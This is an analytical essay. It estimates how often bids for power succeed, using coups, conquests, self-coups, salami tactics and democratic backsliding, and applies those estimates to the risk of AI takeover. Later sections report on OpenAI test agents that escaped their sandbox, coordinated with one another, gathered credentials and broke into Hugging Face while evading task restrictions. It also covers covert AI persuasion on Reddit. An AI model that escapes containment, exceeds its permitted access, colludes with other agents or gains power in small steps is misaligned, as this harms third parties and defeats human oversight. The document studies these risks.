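Stark's curve, which assumes steady growth, gives about 218,000 Christians in the year 200, less than 0.4% of the Roman Empire's 60 million people, and about 34 million in 350, more than half. Local persecution began early, but the first empire-wide measures against Christian worship came around 250, when the curve gives about 1.2 million. The starting number is a guess and real growth was surely uneven, so the curve shows only that steady growth could have been enough. It also illustrates how a group can stay too small to worry a government for most of the time it takes to become too large to suppress.

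Opposition can also limit a movement's power without stopping its growth. Joseph Smith founded the Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, in 1830. Missouri drove them out within a decade, and a mob killed Smith in Illinois in 1844. His successor, Brigham Young, led many Mormons to Utah and became its first territorial governor. The federal government sent troops to replace him in 1857 and later seized church property. In 1890 the church's president advised members to give up polygamy. The church now has more than 17 million members. Whether this counts as a failed bid for power depends on whether one judges it by the church's control of Utah or by the size of its following.

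### What the counts leave out

Even the coup data, the most careful of these records, can be misleading about how often bids for power succeed. Plotters choose when to act, many plots end before anyone counts them, and people can gain power in ways that no list of coups includes.

*Coups and Regimes* sets out the plotters' choice as a gamble. Let p be the chance of success, B the benefit of winning and C the cost of failure, which may be prison or death. A coup is worth attempting when

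p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

This simplifies Carlsmith's inequality by leaving out the separate value for the plotter's present life. If B and C are about equal, plotters should act only when they are more likely to succeed than fail, which seems to fit a success rate of about half.

The fit is less close than it looks. If every plotter waited for at least an even chance and judged it correctly, the average success rate would be well above 50%, because some would have much better odds. So some plotters must have been too optimistic or have acted for other reasons. Idi Amin, for instance, seized power in Uganda in 1971 when President Obote was trying to remove him from his command, so doing nothing was also dangerous. We also have no particular reason to think B equals C. If failure is twice as bad as success is good, the threshold rises to 67%.

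There is still a strong case that plotters are somewhat selective about when they act. Since 1950 there have been 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or roughly one attempt every 25 country-years. Military governments face many more attempts per year in power than other governments do, but about half of attempts succeed under most kinds of government. We would expect this if plotters everywhere waited for good odds and found them more often under military rule.

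Rulers also try to stop plots from forming. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, a 2012 study by Powell, examines "coup-proofing", which includes setting up rival armed forces to make it harder for soldiers to organise. When this works, no coup is attempted, so no failure is recorded. The 50% rate is therefore a poor guide to the chances of an officer who tried to seize power on a randomly chosen day, which would probably be much worse. An AI system able to wait for a good opportunity would have the same advantage as careful plotters.

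Powell and Thyne leave out plots that governments discover before anyone acts, partly because newspapers miss many of them and partly because governments invent plots as an excuse to arrest people. They discarded 167 events from earlier lists because nobody had openly tried to take power. One was an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, which ended with the arrest of eight police officers. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and includes conspiracies as a separate category. Between 1945 and early 2026, it lists 472 coups that succeeded, 408 that failed and 281 that never got beyond planning. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Even that list can't include plots that were abandoned before anyone found out.

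Leaving out quiet successes, by contrast, raises the measured failure rate. In December 1964 South Vietnam's generals dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they left the head of state in office, so Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup. Nor do they count legal pressure, as when Thailand's army chief bluntly advised the prime minister to resign in 2008. They also exclude 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power. These exclusions are sensible for a study of coups, but they remove many of the cases in which someone gained power without a fight.

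A hypothetical example shows how much missing cases can matter. Suppose researchers have recorded 100 attempts, of which 50 succeeded. They then search police archives and find 50 plots the authorities stopped early. They also identify 40 quiet takeovers that nobody had treated as bids for power, of which 32 succeeded.

| Cases included | Bids | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | 100 | 50 | 50% |
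| Recorded attempts and foiled plots | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| Recorded attempts, foiled plots and quiet takeovers | 190 | 82 | 43% |

With the same 80% success rate, about 83 quiet takeover attempts would bring the overall success rate back to 50%, and 200 would raise it to 60%. Nobody knows how many there have really been. The 80% is also hard to estimate, because a general who hints that the president should resign and gets no answer is unlikely to tell anyone he tried.

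### Conquerors and invasive species

Some people think all these comparisons are too reassuring, because the two sides in a coup or a European war have roughly equal abilities. They prefer cases where a small but more capable group faced a much larger one. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligent AI, collects many such cases. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small Spanish force and many local allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men during a civil war. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and cannon to extract trading rights from much larger states. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to collect taxes and run an army across much of India.

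These cases weaken the idea that superior numbers protect people. The conquered societies resisted, but often too late or without unity, and some of their members saw the newcomers as useful allies against an old enemy. Cortés, for example, depended on peoples who hated Aztec rule. An AI system could similarly gain support from governments or companies that wanted help against their rivals.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* selects mostly famous successes, so it cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Small expeditions also failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men, of whom four survived to reach Mexico. The American adventurer William Walker sailed to Nicaragua with about 60 men in 1855 and made himself president the next year. In 1857 an alliance of Central American states forced him out, as one would expect if bids for power provoke opposition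 that stops them. Estimating a base rate would require a list of every small force that attacked a larger society, including those that vanished, and nobody seems to have compiled one. Disease also killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, so the Spanish victories do not show what better weapons and planning could have achieved alone.

The same question of which cases to include arises when one species displaces another. Rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam spread widely and transformed their new environments, but many introduced species never establish themselves. In the 1990s, the ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a "tens rule", under which about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become pests, or about 1% overall. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer looked at fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America. They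 found that about half established themselves and about half of those spread widely, or about 25% overall. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, and it is also unclear whether invasive species are a good model for AI systems.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tries to put such comparisons on a common scale by estimating what share of humanity's present resources a superhuman AGI (AI that is better than people at most kinds of thinking) might control. Its reference classes include new species that were unusually capable, governments and companies, and major inventions. The estimates range from 5% to 60% depending on the reference class, with averages between 16% and 26%.

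The estimated share of resources that a newly capable species takes over depends heavily on the averaging method. It is 6% under a weighted arithmetic mean but 0.014% under a weighted geometric mean of the same inputs, which gives very small values much more influence. The first figure is more than 400 times the second. The estimate also depends on whether humans are treated as a typical capable species or a rare exception. Neither figure is comparable to the 50% for coups, because a share of resources is different from a chance of success.

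Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one it likes better. If one person cites Napoleon to predict failure, another can cite Pizarro to predict success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has complained that people use past cases to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff accepts that choosing a comparison involves judgement but argues that the exercise is still useful. Good forecasters tend to start with a base rate and adjust it, and comparing several classes at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In this case, the comparison with humanity's effect on other animals gives the most reason to worry.

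### Applying the human record to AI

The choice of starting point can matter more than the evidence that follows. With so few regional bids, one needs a rule for turning zero successes into a probability. Freitas-Groff uses one for past inventions that in effect adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. Applied to the five European bids, it gives

0.5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 8%.

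Suppose one person starts from this figure and another from the 50% for coups. Both then learn something about an AI system's position that is three times as likely to be true if its bid will succeed as if it will fail. Each should multiply their odds of success by three, which takes the first person from 1:11 to 3:11, or about 21%, and the second from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. They still disagree about whether the bid will probably fail, even though they agree about the new evidence.

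The better starting figure depends partly on what the AI system is trying to control. Coup leaders take over a single government, and most of its soldiers and officials keep working under the new leaders. A bid to control the whole world would have to overcome many governments that could act separately, so the regional record seems the closer comparison. An AI system could also begin by gaining control of one government and only later face the others.

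Access probably matters as well. Senior officers succeed more than twice as often as outsiders, and an AI system that already ran a government's communications or payments might share some of their advantages. But it might lack the most important one, which is that other officers obey a general partly out of habit and respect. Human plotters have to recruit other people in secret, and any recruit can inform on them. A group of AI copies might keep a secret better, although their makers could inspect them in ways that no government can inspect a conspirator's mind.

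All the human rates also come from contests in which neither side could think much faster than the other. If AI systems stay close to human ability, the record is a reasonable guide to how hard it is to take power from people who resist. As the gap between AI and human ability grows, the record becomes a less reliable guide, and the rates don't show whether the true chance of success is higher or lower. The rates also apply to single attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

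The payroll assistant fits none of these classes well, because its users ask for each new permission. The closest human cases are the quiet takeovers in the table, which researchers have counted least.

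## Power gained in small steps

Quiet takeovers are hard to count because each step can look too minor to record, and they may be hard to stop for the same reason. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank and dips his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper. Soon his parents ask only that he stay in sight.

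Schelling thinks small steps work because most commitments are vague about borderline cases. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border, so there is always some trespass it will tolerate. An opponent can start there and gradually go further. If someone objects, he can call the trespass an accident and try again later.

The usual name for this method, salami tactics, goes back to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s he claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off larger and larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami.

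### Steps that are not worth resisting

*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without starting major wars, defines the term as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*. A *fait accompli* is a change that one side makes without the other's consent. The other side must then accept the change or try to reverse it. In the article's model, it accepts when the losses from fighting back would outweigh the influence it expects to save, now and in the future.

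A simplified version fits in one line. Let L be what the current step takes from the defender, F what all later steps would take, and r the defender's estimate of the chance that those steps will follow. Let q be the chance that resistance works, and K its cost. Resisting is worthwhile when

q × (L + r × F) > K.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival plans ten steps, each of which takes 3 units from the defender. Resisting uses up 10 units and has an 80% chance of stopping the current step and all later ones. Resisting a single step saves only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units on average, so a defender who judges each step separately never resists and loses all 30. If the defender knew the whole plan, it would resist at the first step, because that would save 0.8 × 30 = 24 units on average.

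Most defenders are somewhere in between. They suspect more steps may follow, and the table shows how strong that suspicion must be before they should act.

| Step | Already lost | Still at stake | Suspicion needed to justify resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 35% |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 45% |
| 5 | 12 | 18 | 63% |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 79% |
| 7 | 18 | 12 | Even certainty is not enough |

Each step gives the defender more evidence of a plan but leaves less to save. Whether resistance ever starts depends on which happens faster. From the seventh step on, even a defender who is certain of the plan does better to give up what is left. If each step also increases what the defender would lose by resisting, as growing dependence on an AI system would, resistance stops being worthwhile sooner. When that loss grows by 1 unit per step, the fifth step is the last one worth resisting, and only for a defender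 who is at least about 97% sure of the plan.

The attacker therefore gains by keeping suspicion low. *Salami Tactics* describes states that present their aims as limited, blame private citizens for a seizure, or irreversibly change conditions on the ground. According to the paper, frequent or brazen steps make an attacker's larger ambitions obvious. Schelling says the Soviet Union used these tactics in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. When it placed nuclear missiles there in 1962, the United States responded with a naval blockade. Schelling suggests that a defender who can't punish every small trespass should sometimes react harshly to one that seems not to deserve it, so that no trespass is reliably safe.

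One large difference between these cases and the hypothetical payroll assistant is that the assistant's users do not think of it as a rival. *Salami Tactics* applies the term only to lasting rivalries, in which each side watches the other's gains closely and tends to overestimate its ambitions. The assistant's users would put r close to zero, and many would count each new permission as a gain, which makes L negative for them.

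### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The table has a single defender, but in a society many people have to resist together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats protecting citizens' rights as a coordination problem, because a ruler can usually survive the anger of one group if others keep supporting him.

Suppose a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, and he takes 3 units from one of them. A group that resists loses 1 unit. If both groups resist, the ruler has to give back what he took. If only one does, he keeps it. In total, the injured group loses 1 unit if both resist, 3 if neither does and 4 if it resists alone. It should therefore resist only if it thinks the chance of help is better than one in three. The other group has lost nothing so far and would lose 1 unit by helping, so it has no reason to join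 unless it fears being next or expects the favour to be returned. The ruler can make it even less likely to help by giving it some of what he took.

If each group could rely on the other to resist any violation, the ruler would gain nothing by trying. Weingast calls such limits on power self-enforcing, because officials respect them out of self-interest. But people have to agree on what counts as a violation, and groups with different interests and values rarely do so unaided. A constitution or a pact between political leaders can help by naming the forbidden acts in advance. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the point to legal systems in general. When no central authority punishes violations, people need a shared way to decide which acts deserve punishment.

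Weingast's historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the local power of the Whig party, with support from the rival Tories. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories. In 1688 leading members of both parties backed the invasion that removed him, and the next year Parliament's Declaration of Rights listed things no monarch could do, such as raise taxes without Parliament's consent.

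James made the mistake of threatening both groups at once. A more patient ruler could spread out his violations so that each one hurts different people, and people can disagree about whether it is a violation. An AI system could gain power this way without anyone planning it. Accountants might object when the payroll assistant takes over bookkeeping, and privacy campaigners when it starts to remember conversations, but neither group has much reason to fight for the other. The restrictions at launch were clear enough to serve as Weingast's agreed limits, but the company was free to remove them, so users who saw one removed could not say that a rule had been broken.

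### Small seizures of land

International disputes offer some evidence on how defenders react to a single small loss. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares three ways an armed robber can get a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, threaten him until he hands it over, or snatch it and bet that the man won't attack to get it back. Russia made the same kind of bet when it took Crimea in 2014.

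Altman found 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only one, Argentina's occupation of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No outside country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases. *Salami Tactics* cites his finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by *fait accompli* than by threats.

Altman's data now cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. Since 1945 states have mostly stopped trying to conquer large areas, but they have kept seizing small ones. Several wars began because a state misjudged what the other side would tolerate.

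These results support the idea that people often accept a small loss when recovering it would be dangerous. They are weaker evidence about a long series of losses, since many of the seizures were isolated. Small islands may also be worth little to their owners. A seizure that avoids war can still fail if the attacker later has to withdraw.

Altman favours deterring such seizures with tripwires, which are small forces stationed where an attacker can't advance without fighting them. The Western garrisons in Berlin during the Cold War were too weak to hold the city, but they made it impossible to take a small piece of it quietly. A tripwire removes the option of small steps, so the attacker has to choose between a serious confrontation and not advancing at all. A legal limit on what an AI system may spend without human approval could work similarly if nobody could waive the consequences of breaking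 it.

### Leaders who are already in office

Presidents and prime ministers have more opportunities than most people to gain power in small steps. Researchers have recently begun to count their attempts, but the counts differ enormously because researchers define an attempt in different ways.

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only moves that were both sudden and illegal. Another 90 incidents, more than a third of the candidates, came close but did not meet all the criteria. Goldsmith drew on eight earlier datasets and found they often disagreed about where and when self-coups had happened.

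An incumbent takeover is any expansion of power by a sitting leader at the expense of other institutions, whether sudden or gradual. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) counts 495 such events between 1918 and 2019, by 279 leaders in 132 countries. Examples include Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Xi Jinping in China and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. The average is almost two events per leader, which suggests that many leaders carried out more than one. The count can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it includes only events that significantly reduced the constraints on the leader and leaves out attempts that achieved nothing.

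*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) uses a narrower definition that allows for failure. It defines an "autocoup" as a leader's attempt to stay in office beyond the original limit by getting around the constitution, even if every step is formally legal. Of 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 succeeded. Chin and Wright, in Asia Times (2024), report a similar success rate for 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945.

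| Kind of bid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coups, 1950–2010 | 50% |
| Ordinary coups led by ministers, chiefs of staff or junta members, 1950–2017 | 76% |
| Attempts to stay in office past the original limit, 1945–2023 | 77% |
| Self-coups by elected leaders since 1945 | over 80% |

Leaders succeed more often than coup plotters. Zhu's reasons include that leaders move gradually, control state institutions and appear to act legally. The table suggests that already controlling part of the state matters more than moving gradually. Self-coups are sudden, and Chin and Wright exclude legal extensions such as the one Bolivia's courts approved for Evo Morales in 2017, yet self-coups succeed at least as often as gradual attempts. Generals and ministers, who also control part of the state, do about as well in ordinary coups as presidents who amend constitutions.

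In Zhu's breakdown by method, leaders who abolished term limits, declared themselves rulers for life, or delayed or cancelled elections succeeded in all 25 cases. Those who took the more modest step of legalising re-election succeeded in 26 of 37 cases, or 70%. If people resisted only large and obvious violations, the bolder steps should have failed more often. Zhu attributes the pattern to leaders taking the boldest steps when they already control the courts, the legislature and the army. Many may have gained that control gradually, but the data do not follow them from the beginning.

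The difference between 77% and 50% is also less reliable than it looks. Powell and Thyne judge coups by a seven-day test, while Zhu judges an attempt by whether the leader stayed past a legal deadline. Zhu usually dates an attempt from a decisive event such as a referendum or a vote in the legislature, so a president who hints at a third term, meets an angry response and drops the idea may never be counted. If 45 such failures were missed, the true success rate would be 50%. Zhu also counts a leader who installs a figurehead only if another dataset still lists that leader as the country's real ruler, so all three such cases were necessarily successes.

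Some failures suggest that resistance grows as the steps add up. In Latin America, leaders who sought one additional term often got it, but efforts to stay beyond a second term failed more often. Argentina's president Carlos Menem won a constitutional amendment in 1994 and was re-elected the next year. He then argued that his first term should not count because it had begun under the old constitution, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in 1999. Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua had more influence over the courts, which cleared him to run again in 2011, and the legislature abolished term limits in 2014.

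Another survey of presidents since 2000, by the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues, found that about a third of those who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in office. Roughly a third of these attempts failed, usually because of widespread public opposition rather than court rulings. Term limits are close to what Weingast had in mind, because they set a date and a number of terms, so everyone can see when a president has gone too far. Restrictions on AI systems are rarely so easy to check.

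South Korea shows how quickly people can coordinate when a violation is obvious. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours all 190 members present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end it. Chin and Wright think most failed self-coups collapse because military and party leaders abandon the president, and that large protests make these leaders more likely to do so. The German research institute GIGA attributes Yoon's failure to a swift and united response by opposition parties and civil society, but adds that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. Yoon had loyal officers in important commands.

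### How often decline is reversed

A bid for power that succeeds at first can still fail later, so success rates alone may understate how often opposition works. Researchers have measured how often autocratization, the process by which a country becomes less democratic, is reversed. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies "democratic turnarounds", episodes since 1900 in which democratization closely followed autocratization and was connected with it.

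According to V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy around the world, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in a recovery after democracy had broken down. On average, the reversal came within five years of the start of the decline, and in most of these cases democracy returned to about its previous quality. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a European Union summary of the same research, adds that another 11% stopped before democracy broke down. In total, 57% of these declines were halted or undone.

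Opponents also seem to have become more successful. Over the last 30 years, recoveries followed 54% of breakdowns, or 42% of all declines. This means about 78% of recent declines reached a breakdown, compared with roughly 89% since 1900 if every decline that did not stop early led to a breakdown.

The political scientist Robert Kaufman (2025) also warns against treating democratic collapse as the normal outcome. He cites an estimate that liberal democracies fell from 24% to 19% of countries after 2010, while the share of countries with any kind of democracy stayed close to its all-time high. But he adds that counts of collapse miss a much larger number of cases in which leaders weakened democracy without ending it. An elected leader who takes control of the courts and then stops has still gained power that voters may find hard to take back.

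The timing of these recoveries is a problem for the opposition argument. Most opposition succeeded only after a would-be autocrat had already weakened democracy. In the rarer cases where a decline stopped earlier, the would-be autocrat had usually made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy. Zambia, one of V-Dem's examples of recovery, voted out President Edgar Lungu in 2021 after defaulting on its foreign debt. Elections helped there, as Weingast's model suggests, because they let people who disagree about many things act against a leader on the same day.

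Many recoveries also do not last. Among countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994, nearly 90% failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. Even a short period of autocracy can leave behind repressive laws and loyal officials, which the next ambitious leader can use.

There is some evidence that gradual or legalistic bids for power do more lasting damage to democracy than sudden ones. Zhu compared countries' democracy scores before and after ordinary coups and leaders' extensions of their own terms. Scores fell sharply after a coup but typically returned to their earlier level within two years. After a term extension, they fell and stayed lower over the same period. However, many ordinary coups take place in countries that are already autocracies, where there is often less democracy to lose.

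### Whether gradual AI gains would be safer

Some people find gradual change reassuring. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, doubts that AI systems will suddenly unite and seize the world, partly because he expects many of them to compete. He accepts that AIs may get better at coordinating with one another, but he thinks this will happen gradually. Power would then pass to groups of AIs slowly, and people could see it happening. They would notice any harm before it became extreme and could pull back if it grew too serious.

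Barnett expects people to hand over control while AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. If perfectly coordinated AIs became a danger, he would leave that problem to "our smarter descendants", who would know more about it. On this view, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run.

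One respondent to Barnett accepted that people would notice the harms but doubted they would do enough about them, and gave several examples. Many people still oppose addressing climate change, an example Carlsmith also cited. The danger of COVID-19 was visible in January 2020, but the United States effectively prevented testing, and the response became a partisan fight. Countries still keep nuclear weapons ready to launch on warning of an attack. Ransomware and fake pornography continue partly because nobody can recall software that anyone is free to copy. The respondent expected dangerous AI to emerge over a few years and people to waste most of that time.

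These examples include only failures, but there have also been successes. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out of the chemicals responsible. But a small number of companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes soon became available, so K in the inequality was low. Fossil fuels are much harder to give up because almost everyone uses them. The payroll assistant would be fairly easy to give up at first, like the chemicals, but would become harder to give up over time, like fossil fuels.

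Barnett's argument needs people to become alarmed while they can still pull back without losing too much. In the ten-step example, a defender who first noticed the pattern at the seventh step would have noticed it "gradually" but would still lose everything. In a related objection, another respondent asked how anyone could know that a solution would still exist once AIs were in charge. Barnett answered that a problem which is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable is usually better left to people, or other agents, with more intelligence and information. That is reasonable when waiting leaves the options open, but it is a poor rule when the main danger is losing the ability to correct the problem.

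A third respondent questioned whether the change would stay gradual. If AI systems with harmful aims gained an advantage over people, they might expect better safety research to remove it soon, and so use it quickly. Barnett replied that this assumes a united group of such systems, which he thinks unlikely, but he agreed that a very rapid shift would be hard to manage peacefully. The respondent imagined AIs that could own property but not vote, and that came to own over 95% of all capital within a few years. Human governments might then tax or confiscate most of it, which would give the AIs a reason to stop them. Barnett proposes building institutions flexible enough to adapt before anyone has a reason to overthrow them.

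People have reversed, either early or late, more than half of the democratic declines that began in democracies, which gives Barnett some support. But they often did so because a ruler wrecked the economy or lost an election he still had to hold. An AI system that gained its position by making firms more productive would give people fewer economic reasons to turn against it, and it would not have to stand for election.

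## Noticing an AI's influence and tracing it to its source

Barnett's case for gradual change assumes that people can see power passing to AI systems. To do anything about it, they also need to know which system to act against. Nobody in Seoul had to ask who had declared martial law in December 2024. An AI's opponents may start with much less information, and they have four questions to answer:

1. Did something happen?
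2. Did an AI do it?
3. Which AI was it, and whose?
4. Was the AI following instructions?

People may fail to notice an AI's influence, or may notice it without learning which AI was responsible or who directed it. Suppose that public support for restricting the hypothetical payroll assistant falls by four percentage points in a year. People may not notice the fall, or may take it for an ordinary change of opinion. If researchers trace it to thousands of online posts, they may still not know whether people or an AI wrote them. If an AI did, it could be one of several that companies sell or one that anyone can download. Even if the posts came from the payroll assistant, researchers may not know whether its owner ordered them, its users asked for them, or the assistant suggested them unprompted.

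The right response depends on who is behind the influence. A secret campaign by the assistant's owner might call for prosecution, while users who ask for help with their own letters are taking part in ordinary politics. If the campaign started with the assistant, someone has to retrain or withdraw it, and fining the users would achieve nothing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two companies had to answer all four questions about a real event. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several login credentials.

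Hugging Face's own AI tools had helped detect the intrusion. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It could then say that AI agents had broken in, but it did not know whose they were. It wrongly suggested that they ran either on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The attack was still unattributed when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* a few days later.

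The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It had been using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without open access to the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

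The source of the intrusion was found partly by luck. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in the company's systems, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day and told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

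Some people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were passing messages through a shared software server. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, and on 5 July staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaw, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders deciding whether to continue did not have all the evidence that OpenAI had, and they did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

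The scale of the attack also took weeks to establish. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that until late August people had assumed only one or two agents were involved.

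The larger number came from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

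Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the agents had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. Between 16 and 20 July, nobody could have ruled out that the agents came from such a company.

### Whether the agents went rogue

By late July it was publicly known that the agents were OpenAI's, but experts disagreed about whether they had done what OpenAI asked. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes two of them. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had done so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals.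 He said breaking into another firm's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

The later evidence favours Hobbhahn. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was instructed to attack its target through one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. Some also noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. Of the 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage a reader quotes in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

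Woodward was right that the agents' behaviour grew out of the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Both companies first thought the agents had broken in to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to get correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

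It is also unclear whose instructions count. Agents on the message board gave one another assignments, and one sent hundreds. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, which may be why the agents treated these assignments as legitimate. In one case, an agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Training may also have contributed in another way, since OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and that the training had reinforced this habit. An agent can therefore disobey its instructions while doing something its training rewarded.

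Some of the agents came close to "going rogue" in Carlsmith's sense, which involves seeking power. They gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group even when their own task did not require them. But the published evidence connects these efforts to passing a test, and none of it shows agents trying to gain control over people. Even with the agents' written reasoning available, investigators could not give a simple yes or no answer about whether the agents had gone rogue.

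### Influence without a break-in

Investigators of a computer break-in can start with altered files and stolen credentials. When an AI persuades people, the only evidence may be that they changed their minds, which is hard to trace to the AI because people often do so for other reasons.

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Without telling the forum's members, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. In an unpublished draft, they reported that these comments changed users' minds several times as often as human comments normally did, and that users had never raised concerns that an AI might have written them. The members found out in April 2025 only because the researchers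 had told the forum's moderators.

The persuasion result calls for caution because the researchers compared their comments with the forum's usual record and did not randomly assign readers to human or AI arguments. People who visit this forum have also volunteered to have their views challenged. The readers did not know that an experiment was taking place, let alone who was behind it. That failure to notice is more troubling, because they were attentive and had every reason to examine arguments closely.

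The researchers ran a few dozen accounts at most. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about much larger groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate how people behave in groups. Crude networks of fake accounts are often easy to spot because the accounts post the same text. Agents that each write in their own style, remember past conversations and react to replies would remove that clue.

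*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes AI swarms from AI-written personas that people direct. The agents in a swarm keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue their aim with some independence. According to the paper, the components already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Someone who can see only the posts would struggle to tell a swarm from personas that people direct, because the two differ in who makes the decisions.

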